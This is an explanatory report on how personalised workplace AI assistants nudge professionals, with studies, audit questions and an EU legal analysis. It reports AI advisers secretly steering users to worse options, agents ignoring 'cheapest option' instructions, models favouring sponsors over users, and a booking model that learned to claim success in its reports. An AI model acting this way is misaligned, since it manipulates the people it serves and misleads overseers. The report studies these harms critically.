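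If an assistant has a user model, its slant could be harder to discount. In the experiment, the opening message normally included the person's leaning, so it was clear what the chatbot was agreeing with. If an assistant infers from the developer's record that she dislikes upgrades, it could give her reasons to wait even though she hasn't expressed a view, and she can't correct for a slant she doesn't know about. The experiment also involved no memory or repeated use.

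A user's confidence is not a good sign that the assistant is helping. People became more confident after chatting, whether the task had a correct answer or was a matter of taste.

A buyer can adapt the method with little effort. They ask the assistant twice whether to upgrade a certain component, saying once that they are inclined to upgrade it and once that they are inclined to leave it, and count the arguments for and against in each answer. Asking again with the user model switched on and no inclination stated shows whether the assistant slants its answer towards the preference it has inferred.

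### When the assistant chooses for its user

An assistant can narrow someone's choices without changing their mind, by choosing on their behalf. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150. GPT-5-mini then picked the same number of items for each person, once with no information about them and once with a 20-line profile that another model had written from their past ChatGPT messages.

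The researchers measured how distinctive and how diverse the choices were. Distinctive choices were those that avoided popular items. The researchers measured diversity both by the spread of choices across genres and by how much the chosen items differed from each other, which is called psychological diversity.

| Compared with people's own choices | Distinctiveness | Spread across genres | Psychological diversity |
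|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a profile | Much lower (−2.20) | Higher (+0.29) | Higher (+0.29) |
| Agent with a profile | Higher (+0.74) | No clear difference | Lower (−0.18) |

The figures are in standard deviations. The personalised agent made each person's selections less like other people's and also less varied. For example, someone with one unusual interest and several ordinary ones might get a list devoted to the unusual one.

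Only part of this result held in the other study by Matz and colleagues, which used data from 1,000 Facebook users. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a person already followed. Compared with random picks from the same pairs, the personalised agent's choices were less diverse on both measures, but also slightly less distinctive. The loss of diversity is therefore the more dependable finding, and the gain in distinctiveness may depend on the options available.

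The catalogue experiment also varied the order of the items, which was random, chosen by ChatGPT, or personalised by ChatGPT. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or diverse people's own choices were. People have settled tastes in films, and order can matter far more where they do not, as Zimmermann and Renaud found with Wi-Fi networks. Still, the result is a reason to let an assistant sort the options and leave the final choice to the user.

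Diversity fell further when the agent chose items one at a time, and when it used a person's earlier choices of the same kind instead of a general profile. Coding assistants often do both, suggesting one package at a time based on the packages a developer has used before.

Less variety can help a company, because it has fewer packages to maintain. It becomes a problem if the developer never comes across a better package, or if a flaw in one package exposes every service that depends on it. The agents in these studies made choices for people, so the studies do not show that anyone's own tastes changed. To show that, researchers would need to measure the same people's preferences repeatedly.

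### Personalisation or repeated use

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) took such measurements at Google DeepMind and reported them in *Tailored to you*. In their trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot: one that remembered nothing between sessions, one that received summaries of the earlier conversations, and one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

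Most of the changes over the five days occurred in all three groups. People felt closer to the chatbot, rated it more competent and useful, and reported deeper conversations. Personalisation did not speed up any of these changes, although people could tell that the personalised versions knew more about them.

After the last session, participants had to think of unusual uses for a household object, and an AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. The researchers led participants to believe that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. Neither form of personalisation significantly increased how many of the impossible suggestions people accepted, and the margins of error rule out an increase of more than about 0.2 standard deviations.

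People who had used the version with memory accepted more of the plausible suggestions, by 0.17 standard deviations. This result was exploratory (*p* = 0.027), and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct it for the many comparisons they made, so it could easily be chance. Accepting a plausible suggestion is also not overreliance, because there is nothing wrong with the suggestion. The result justifies running another trial, but not changing how assistants are designed.

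Another result is closer to a change in what people want. After five days, people whose chatbot had no personalisation and people whose chatbot had memory both felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot used the questionnaire stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person. The equivalent at work would be a junior developer who stops taking questions to the security specialist. A company could detect this by counting how often the developer consults the specialist.

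Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot separate the effect of using AI from the effect of answering the same questions day after day. It does show that a company should compare a personalised assistant with an unpersonalised one that people use equally often. Otherwise, the company might attribute changes to the user model that any assistant would cause.

The trial is weaker evidence about long-term use at work. Its five sessions totalled less than two hours, which a developer could spend with a coding assistant in one morning. The chatbots used only what people had told them and were instructed not to speculate further, whereas workplace assistants infer habits from behaviour. The researchers also did not train the chatbots on users' reactions, so the feedback loop that favours nudge A could not operate. The assistant's influence could be weaker or stronger at work than in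 the trial, because a bad upgrade can fail a test within minutes, unlike relationship advice, but a developer under deadline has more reason to accept whatever is offered.

Studies of persuasion also find that personalisation adds little. In the political experiments, AISI found that tailoring arguments to the person added less than one percentage point to their effect. Telling the models to emphasise facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to persuade.

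The influence itself can still be large. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) summarises two years of research with over 80,000 participants and reports that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and other experts in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their topics and prepared in advance, and it was almost three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations. After coaching, the experts could match the AI when it was limited to human speed and length, which suggests that its advantage came from delivering a lot of information quickly.

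An auditor who examines only an assistant's model of the user could miss most of the assistant's influence. Even with no information about a developer, an assistant can produce ten fluent reasons for an upgrade in the time she needs to assess one. Limiting it to the two or three most important reasons, with links to the evidence, may protect her judgement more than deleting her profile would.

### Checks for a company to run

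The assistant's reward should depend on the same outcomes the company counts when it tests the nudges, with points for safe upgrades and deductions for failed releases. The evidence can't come from the assistant's own report, or the assistant could learn to claim success, as the booking model did. Waiting two weeks for the outcomes slows the learning, but rewarding the assistant sooner would teach it the wrong thing. When the outcome takes years to appear, as with many security flaws, a specialist can grade a random sample of accepted suggestions.

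The company can track preferences by measuring how varied people's choices are. One of the measures that Matz and colleagues used, normalised entropy, works for packages as well as for films:

variety = −Σ *p* log *p* ÷ log *k*

Here *k* is the number of available packages and *p* is the share of a developer's services that use each one. The result is 1 if she uses them all equally and 0 if she uses only one. Suppose she starts the year using four packages for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of her services, and ends it at 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%. Her score falls from 0.92 to 0.42.

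That fall means little without a holdout group, because the company may have told everyone to standardise on one package. Given the DeepMind results, the best comparison has one group of developers with the personalised assistant, one with the same assistant but no user model, and one without its suggestions. All three groups should occasionally choose a package from a plain list in random order, with the assistant off. If a developer's choices are narrow only while the assistant is on, the assistant is restricting what she picks. If they stay narrow on the plain list, her own preferences or habits have probably changed.

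With 100 developers in each group, a company could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of 0.17, the size of DeepMind's exploratory result, would take about 540 people per group, so vendors are better placed to run this test than most of their customers.

A measured change is not necessarily bad, and the people it affects can help judge it. Akbulut and colleagues use the term "reflective endorsement" for a user's approval of what has happened after thinking it over. They write about the personal information people share, but the same question applies to habits. The company could show the developer the shift in her use of packages and ask whether she would have chosen it. Someone other than the assistant should ask, some weeks after the change, and she should be able to undo it easily.

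Tracking whether people keep using an assistant is a poor substitute for asking them whether they enjoy it. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes studies in which people sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less. From usage data alone, they would have seemed increasingly satisfied.

Answers given afterwards have a weakness too, because someone whose preferences have shifted will tend to judge the shift by her new preferences. The company can reduce this problem by also asking at the start. The developer might say in January that she wants to deal with warnings sooner but still compare packages herself. If by December she has stopped comparing them and says she does not miss it, her two answers conflict, and it is worth discussing this with her before the assistant treats the new habit as her preference.

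## Judging whether the influence is acceptable

Suppose that in December the developer is happy with her new habits, and the company's tests show fewer outdated components and no loss of skill. She could still object that nobody asked her before changing how she works. Her objection is about when one person may steer another, so more measurements would not settle it. Economists, lawyers and philosophers debated this question before assistants could learn their users' habits.

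### The argument for nudging

In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein named their position libertarian paternalism. It is paternalism because it steers people for their own good, and libertarian because it leaves them free to refuse. The argument rests on three premises:

- Whoever designs a choice has to present it somehow, and any presentation influences people.
- Some presentations leave people better off, "as judged by themselves".
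- Opting out is cheap, so people who disagree lose little.

A canteen, for instance, has to put something at the front of the counter. If most customers would like to eat more salad, and those who want lasagne can easily reach past it, the canteen may as well put the salad there.

An assistant learns its nudges from each user, shows different ones to different people and keeps changing them, whereas the salad sits in the same place for everyone. These differences make all three premises harder to defend.

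### Whether a neutral option exists

Some package has to come first in a list, but the assistant does not have to choose it from a record of the developer's habits. It could sort the packages by name, shuffle them each time, or make her pick with nothing preselected. Shuffling still favors the top package, but over many choices every package benefits equally and nobody is steering her. The need to present the choice in some way therefore does not justify keeping a record of her habits.

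Neutral ordering can lead to worse choices, though. In Zimmermann and Renaud's experiment, far more people chose a secure Wi-Fi network when secure ones came first. A designer who knows this and still shuffles the list accepts that many people will connect to insecure networks. Shuffling makes more sense when the options are about equally good or the designer can't tell which is better. When one option is clearly safer, the designer can put it first for everyone, which, like shuffling, doesn't require a user model.

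### Whose standard the assistant uses

An assistant usually infers what would leave users better off instead of asking them, so it can end up serving a standard they never held. In *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), researchers gave 13 AI agents personal information, such as an email inbox or a profile, and had them choose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Across 325,000 experiments, eight of them systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users than for less wealthy users who made the same request.

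A wealthy traveller may prefer a better flight, so some of those guesses could have been right. But some agents kept doing this after the user told them to find the cheapest option. Those agents failed Thaler and Sunstein's test, because the user had stated the standard. Hiding financial details from the agents largely removed the gap. Hiding other details did not help, and for insurance it widened the gap by up to 40%, because the agents relied more on the remaining clues to wealth.

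Even an accurate record of a user's habits describes the past. According to a summary by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, its researcher Michael Schrage argues that an agent perfectly aligned with what someone wanted yesterday can lock them into being the person they were then. The developer may want to get better at judging components, but her record shows only that she closes warnings. Judging the influence by her own standard includes considering what she is trying to become, which the assistant can learn only by asking her.

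### What it takes to opt out

The developer can untick a preselected box in a second, but she can't object to the order of a list if she doesn't know that the assistant arranged it for her. Users who all get the same screen can compare notes, and outsiders can inspect it, but if each developer gets a different screen, none of them can easily tell what is unusual about her own.

A nudge that keeps changing is harder to refuse. If a professional ignores a reminder, the assistant may try other wording, and then another time of day. Suppose it makes 40 such choices a day. Examining each for 15 seconds would take her ten minutes a day, or about 37 hours over 220 working days. Opting out is easy only if a single setting turns off all the personalisation and leaves the rest of the assistant working.

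### The argument from self-government

Yeung objects that hypernudges channel people's attention and decisions in directions the choice architect prefers. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Such manipulation can cost people money, but Susser and colleagues think it does deeper harm to autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life.

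A nudge can wrong someone even when it helps them. Suppose an assistant has learned that a developer gives in to the third reminder on a Friday afternoon, and it uses this to get her to upgrade a component. The upgrade is sound and she is glad of it. But she agreed because she was worn down, and she would probably give a different reason if a colleague asked. She has lost some control over her work without knowing it.

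In IEET's *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, the philosopher John Danaher discusses Yeung's paper and worries about the same loss across a whole society. As more decisions run through algorithms, people could become subjects of a system they have no real part in creating or controlling. Workplaces are an obvious place for this to happen. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) mention that the ride-hailing company Uber has explored ways to influence its drivers' behaviour as well as its customers'.

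A definition based on exploitation is hard to apply to an assistant that found the Friday trick by trial and error, because nobody at the vendor may have intended the trick or even know about it. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) offers a definition that fits this case better. It describes manipulation as sometimes hidden but always careless, because the manipulator wants a result and doesn't care whether the method shows the other person a good reason for it. An assistant that learns only from acceptances is careless in this way, since it will use a clear explanation or a wearying third reminder, depending on which is accepted more often. An auditor can check for this carelessness without knowing anyone's intentions, by looking at what the assistant is rewarded for and which methods its designers have ruled out.

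### How defenders of nudging reply

An assistant's influence isn't acceptable just because people influence each other all the time. A senior colleague who recommends a package also steers the developer, and nobody calls that manipulation, but the developer knows who is advising her and can ask why. The colleague also hasn't tested 40 ways of asking to find the one that works on her.

Defenders can also question how strong the influence is. In the experiment described in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much to donate after talking to a chatbot or another person, or after no advice. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. Advice that people like therefore does not necessarily change what they do. The experiment is weaker evidence about an assistant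 that has nudged its user in one direction for a year. A vendor that uses this defence also undermines its own sales case, because nudges too weak to threaten anyone's autonomy are probably too weak to be worth buying.

If a nudge is a problem because it is hidden, the obvious remedy is to disclose it. Explaining the options need not weaken a nudge, so a company with a good secure default has little reason to hide it. Unfortunately, a harmful nudge may also keep working after it is disclosed.

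In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two funds that tracked the same index. The fees made one fund pay more whatever the index did, but this was hard to see. According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), 64% of people chose the better fund without advice. That share rose to 87% when a chatbot promoted the better fund and fell to 34% when it promoted the worse one. Another group heard that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank's earnings depended on their choice. This disclosure made practically no difference when the chatbot promoted the worse fund, with 35% choosing the better one.

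Compared with no advice, the chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. A chatbot this persuasive does more good than harm only if it promotes the better option more than 55% of the time, so an assistant that guesses its users' interests barely better than chance would leave them worse off than no assistant. In a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg concludes that transparency about the use of AI is not enough, and that providers should have to align advice with customers' interests and submit to monitoring and audits.

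Disclosure still has some value, particularly when it is specific. A developer who reads "Preselected by the security team because this service handles card numbers" can check the reason and knows whom to ask, which she can't do with a general notice such as "This assistant personalises your experience".

Yeung argues that notice and consent do not settle whether such influence is legitimate. At work there are further reasons to doubt that consent in advance is enough. An employee may not feel free to refuse a tool that her employer chose. She would also be agreeing to nudges that do not exist yet, because the assistant has not yet learned them.

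Consent carries more weight when it covers specific methods. The developer might accept one reminder after each commit but rule out any use of data about her working hours or mood. People sometimes want help resisting their own later impulses, as when someone going to a party hands a friend the car keys. A rule the developer sets on a calm morning is better evidence of what she wants than a click on Friday afternoon. The company should ask again whenever the purpose or methods change, and she should be able to refuse without penalty.

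### Relying on users to notice

A company might hope to avoid all this because it assumes people will complain if an assistant works against them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 233 people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in September 2026.

Each participant faced three decisions. For some people these were financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and for others emotional, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Every decision had one best option and three worse ones, for example a product that locked the buyer into a subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The adviser had their personality profile and was either neutral, secretly trying to promote one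 of the worse options, or secretly trying to do so using established psychological tactics. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), an adviser with a secret aim was told it would score 100 points if the person ended up with the option it was promoting, 50 for another inferior one and none for the best.

The advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds that people preferred the worse option by roughly five to eight. If 30% of people would otherwise prefer the worse option, multiplying the odds by five raises that to 68%, a little over twice as many. The shift was up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and up to 20 for emotional ones. Adding the psychological tactics did not reliably increase the shift.

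Most participants called their adviser helpful all the same:

| Adviser | Called helpful, financial decisions | Called helpful, emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

For emotional decisions, satisfaction ratings could not have distinguished the neutral adviser from the one that had a hidden aim but used no tactics. In the financial decisions, 13% of those whose adviser had a hidden aim mentioned a possible ulterior motive without prompting, and 29% did when it also used tactics. For emotional decisions, the figures were 8% and 10%. The tactics seem to have made the adviser easier to catch without making it more effective, so a system that learned to avoid complaints would probably drop the tactics and keep the hidden aim.

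The decisions were hypothetical, and each group had only about 40 people. Sabour and colleagues did not ask directly about ulterior motives, so some participants may have had doubts they didn't mention. Few employers would deliberately give an assistant such a hostile aim. But expertise may not offer much protection. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) studied physicians using a deliberately misleading assistant. Most of those it led into harmful decisions reported nothing unusual about it.

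Complaints are more useful for detecting a widespread problem than for protecting any one person. If an assistant steered all 300 of the company's developers and 13% of them became suspicious, about 40 people could report it. If it steered only the six most susceptible, there would be a 43% chance that none of them became suspicious. The company should make suspicions easy to report, but a lack of reports is very weak evidence that the assistant isn't steering anyone. According to The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026), the researchers want transparent and accountable mechanisms to protect people from hidden motives. Given what happened with the disclosed bank chatbot, accountability probably matters more than transparency.

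### When the nudge protects someone else

Many nudges at work protect someone other than the professional being nudged. The developer's encryption default protects the people whose card numbers she handles, and a reminder to a doctor protects the patient. Such nudges are not paternalistic towards the professional, so they are easier to justify than the kind Thaler and Sunstein defend, which steer people for their own good. Even someone who believes that adults may take whatever risks they like with their own lives can object to risks they impose on others.

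The company can judge the influence against a written security policy, which involves much less guesswork than inferring what the developer herself would consider better for her. A hospital can likewise use a clinical guideline. An auditor can read either document, and a professional who thinks it is wrong can argue against it.

This argument supports the aim of a nudge, but not every method. If a plain reminder would get a doctor to check a patient's kidney function, the hospital cannot justify using flattery or alarm. An employer also needs to do more than say that a nudge helps patients, which even the Penn trials could not fully establish.

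Professionals also have a stronger objection to steering than the canteen's customers do. People consult a doctor instead of relying on the guideline alone, partly because their case may be an exception. They rely on the doctor to notice if it is, and the doctor has to answer for the result. A nudge that makes professionals agree with the assistant more often can remove the independent check they are there to provide.

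*How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) summarises a trial in which 50 professional analysts used Anthropic's coding agent to study a policy's effects and then recommended whether to continue it. A coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour on four decisions about the analysis and on the recommendation. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know about the coin flip.

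Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that users went with the agent's preference on the four decisions about the analysis 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the coin flips that set its preferences on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A reviewer who checked only whether the agent had pushed a conclusion could therefore miss most of its influence.

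Both options were defensible each time, so the analysts were not necessarily making mistakes. But the agent's influence can make second opinions less informative. Two analysts who were each equally likely to choose either option on their own would agree half the time. If both use an agent with the same preference and each follows it 86% of the time, they agree about 76% of the time, and their client may mistake the added agreement for independent confirmation.

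Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. The Transmitter describes a similar lack of awareness in an older experiment, in which researchers altered listing prices and swayed experienced estate agents as much as students. The students admitted the influence, but the estate agents largely insisted that they had used professional judgement. Someone who has to answer for a decision needs to know what influenced it, so the record should show the assistant's suggestion next to the professional's own reasons.

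### Three cases

In their book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein adopt the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, which says that a government should not use a policy it would be unwilling to defend in public. Employers can apply the same test.

Suppose a company turns encryption on by default for every new service. It can say so on the settings page, explain why, and let developers turn it off for a service that holds only invented data. The default protects customers, follows a written policy and requires no user model. Developers have as much control as before, because someone had to choose the initial setting. This nudge is acceptable, and the company would arguably be at fault if it left encryption off to stay neutral. A personalised default would be harder to defend, because customers would bear the risk of a wrong guess.

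At Penn, documented conversations about serious illness became less common as a morning or afternoon session went on. A hospital might therefore send its reminders late in a session, when doctors are likely to be tired. It could also use that timing to get them to agree to something they would question when rested. To tell the two uses apart, the hospital can compare what doctors do after the prompt with what they do when rested.

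Suppose rested doctors start the conversation with 15 of every 100 suitable patients and tired doctors with 10. A prompt that raises the tired doctors' figure to 14 brings them closer to their own rested judgement. Suppose instead that rested doctors accept a suggested early discharge for 20 of every 100 patients and tired doctors for 25. A prompt that raises the tired doctors' figure to 40 exploits their fatigue. The comparison works only if the patients are similar, and rested doctors can be wrong too, but it is far more informative than asking whether doctors like the prompt.

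Even the helpful prompt should be used only if the doctors agreed to it beforehand, while rested. The hospital can time it by the clock or the number of patients seen, so it doesn't need sensors or a profile of each doctor's stamina. The hospital should also ask whether the prompt has become a substitute for shorter shifts.

An assistant may favour the option that is cheaper for the employer. Suppose a hospital's ordering screen preselects the cheaper of two wound dressings. If they heal equally well, the hospital can print "equally effective, lower cost" beside the box, and few doctors would mind. If the cheaper dressing heals more slowly, the hospital saves money by giving the patient worse care, so the need to protect others, which can justify a nudge, counts against this one. The doctor who signs the order also can't tell the patient about a trade-off that the screen hides.

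A hospital with a limited budget may have good reasons not to pay for the better dressing. In that case it should set an open rule, with a way to request exceptions. Such a mandate leaves the doctor less freedom than a nudge would, but it can show more respect for the doctor's judgement, because doctors and patients can see the rule and contest it.

This case also arises without anyone designing a screen. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), by Wu, Liu and colleagues, tested how language models handle conflicts between a user's interests and a company's. Most models favoured the company in many of the situations. For example, 83% of the time Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that AI agents may be steered towards the interests of the companies that develop or deploy them. Those companies include employers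 that deploy an assistant, even if they sell no advertising.

### Teaching or asking instead of steering

Boosting, an alternative to nudging, means improving people's ability to make decisions. It avoids much of the argument about autonomy, because people generally know when someone is teaching them and can use what they learn for their own purposes.

Teaching developers to think in whole numbers instead of percentages is one example. Suppose a scanner flags 90% of the components that attackers could exploit and about 5% of the rest. If 10 out of 1,000 components are exploitable, it flags 9 of those 10 and about 50 of the other 990, so only 9 of its 59 warnings, or 15%, are real. Given only the percentages, many people would conclude that a warning is nearly always right. A developer who learns to do this calculation can judge a new scanner next year, with or without an assistant. She may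 also see why closing a warning without looking is understandable but risky.

The assistant could also ask a question, such as what an attacker could reach through this component. Questions leave more of the reasoning to her, but they can also steer her. Asking only when she declines an upgrade penalizes declining, so the assistant should ask the same question whichever option she picks.

For the company's 300 developers and 36,000 routine warnings a year, the costs might look like this:

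| Approach | Developers' time | When the assistant is off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure default | Almost none | The default remains if it is built into the system | People may never learn why it matters |
| A 30-second question at every warning | 300 hours a year | The questions stop | People start to answer without thinking |
| A two-hour course | 600 hours, once | The skill remains for as long as people remember it | It depends on motivation and practice |

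Teaching suits decisions that require judgement and come up often enough for people to stay in practice. It is a poor way to get encryption switched on, because a developer who forgets once can expose every customer. An employer can also misuse teaching by training staff to cope with a badly designed tool and then blaming them when they fail. The payment company would do best to preset the options that have a clear answer, teach developers how to assess components, and ask them only about the few upgrades that could do serious damage.

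### Questions for an auditor

An auditor can ask the company these questions about each nudge. A "no" is a reason to withdraw the nudge until someone fixes the problem.

1. Has the company written down what the nudge is for and who benefits from it?
2. Does the screen give the real reason for the nudge, in words the user can check?
3. Does the nudge serve an aim that the user has stated or a rule that the user can read, and not just an inferred preference?
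4. Can the user turn off all personalisation with one setting, without losing other functions or standing with a manager?
5. Have the designers ruled out methods that rely on tiredness, fear or flattery, and does the assistant's log confirm that it doesn't use them?
6. Do rested users with enough time and information choose the favoured option about as often as nudged users do?
7. If the auditor swaps the prices on a test copy, so that the other option becomes cheaper for the employer, does the assistant still favour the option that is better for the patient or customer?
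8. Does the record of each important decision show what the assistant suggested as well as the professional's reasons?
9. Has the company compared the personalised nudge with a uniform one, a question or training, and found that these work less well?

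## Assigning responsibility and meeting the law

An assistant that passes such an audit can still contribute to a serious failure. The company then has to work out who could have prevented it. Regulators and courts may have to do the same, using laws that mostly do not mention nudges.

### One breach and three parties

Suppose the default drift described earlier leads to a breach. The payment developer turned off certificate checks for a test server in February. In November, her assistant turns them off by default for a service that sends card numbers to a fraud-screening firm. She is close to a deadline and releases the service without opening the security settings. An attacker impersonates the firm's server and collects 20,000 card numbers.

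| | What they controlled | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to open the settings, change them and release the service | That the checks were off, if she had looked, but not why, unless the screen gave the source |
| Employer | Which assistant staff use, whether learned presets can affect security settings, and what someone checks before release | That more services departed from its secure settings than it had approved, if it had counted them |
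| Vendor | What the assistant infers, how long it keeps an inference, and how the screen displays a preset | That exceptions for test servers can reappear in live services, if it had tested for this |

The developer made the last click, so investigators could easily blame her and look no further. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because someone with little control over an automated system takes the blame, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

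Her employer has less excuse, because the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires companies to accept only trusted certificates when they send card numbers over public networks. That rule applied whatever the developer preferred, so the employer should not have let a learned preference control the setting. The vendor could have prevented the problem for all its customers by excluding security settings from what the assistant learns.

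### What the record should contain

A basic log would show only that the developer released a service with the checks off. To assign responsibility fairly, an investigator also needs to know:

- what the assistant preset, and what else it offered
- which entry in the user model led to the preset, and what evidence that entry rested on
- what the screen displayed, what it put behind a click, and which warnings the assistant hid
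- whether the developer opened the setting, kept it or changed it, and whether an agent acted for her
- which version of the assistant and of the company's rules applied at the time

If the screen displayed "Certificate checks: off, copied from your test server" and she dismissed a warning about card data, she shares the responsibility. If the setting was behind a link marked "Recommended for you", the vendor bears much more of it. If the vendor offered a way to lock security settings and the employer declined it, the employer is mainly at fault.

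Records from other services can show how much the preset mattered. Suppose the assistant preset the checks to off in 50 similar services and developers left them off in 45. In another 50, it preset them to on and developers turned them off in only 2. Assume that the services are comparable and that any developer who would turn the checks off would also leave them off. Then 43 of the 45 services left without checks, or about 96%, would have had them if the preset had been on. Punishing one developer for leaving the checks off would be unlikely to prevent the next breach, because nine in ten developers given the same preset did so too.

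### Who answers to the customers

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, the employer is responsible to the cardholders. It decides why and how to use their data, so it is the "controller" and must keep the data secure. Cardholders can claim compensation for any damage. In a 2024 case against the German company juris, the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller can't avoid liability just by blaming someone who acted under its authority.

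Whether the employer can recover its losses from the vendor depends largely on their contract. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It makes manufacturers liable when defects cause injuries, damage to private property or loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would do more for a patient injured because of a hospital's assistant than for the cardholders.

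The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, which use them professionally. According to *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, employees who follow company procedures are not deployers. Their employer therefore has the deployer's duties.

### The ban on manipulative AI

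The AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain that the ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
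3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines are not binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*), but they show how it interprets the ban.

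An encryption default with an honest explanation falls outside the ban because it uses none of these techniques. The preset in the breach led to harm, and harm to cardholders counts under the ban, but the preset looks more like a design fault than manipulation. The ban would be more likely to apply if the screen had called the preset "recommended", since the guidelines treat misleading information as a possible deceptive technique.

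An assistant that wears the developer down with a third reminder on Friday afternoons also comes closer to being banned. The guidelines cover systems that learn manipulation from human feedback, so nobody has to have intended it. Regulators normally consider the effect on an average person, but they may look at specific individuals when the manipulation is personalised. The ban still would not apply here, because getting her to install a good upgrade causes no significant harm. It might apply if a hospital's assistant used the same method to get tired doctors to discharge patients too early.

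The harm threshold thus leaves employers free to use some methods they may have good reason to reject. The guidelines' example is security training that sends staff fake phishing messages. This training may exploit their biases without their knowledge, but it is temporary, beneficial and not significantly harmful.

The Act separately bans AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their face, voice or typing rhythm, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer could not use a webcam to detect when the developer is frustrated and time nudges accordingly.

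### When an assistant becomes high-risk

The AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these include systems intended to allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. An assistant that only suggests upgrades does neither. But if a manager used its records to rank developers, the employer could be changing the system's purpose and so take on the provider's duties too. The Act exempts some low-risk uses, but not systems that profile people.

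The rules for these workplace systems will apply from 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them from August 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which may include some clinical assistants.

Providers will have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act defines this bias as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output, so it does not separate automation bias from overreliance. Awareness is a modest requirement, because a company could warn staff about automation bias without checking whether they catch planted errors. For systems that keep learning, providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

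Employers will have to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. In the breach, nine months passed between the test server and the new service, so six months would not have been enough. A company should keep the record of a security exception for as long as any service depends on that exception.

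Providers and deployers of ordinary assistants must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty in July, and companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

### The user model under data protection law

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including their performance at work and their behaviour. Recording that the developer "dismisses warnings about outdated components" fits this definition. The GDPR therefore applies to a nudge that uses this record, even if the nudge is helpful. An encryption default that is the same for everyone needs no data about her.

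The developer can ask to see the data and have errors corrected. Employees often can't refuse freely, so their consent is a weak legal basis for using the data, and employers commonly rely on their own "legitimate interests" instead. When they do, she can object to the profiling.

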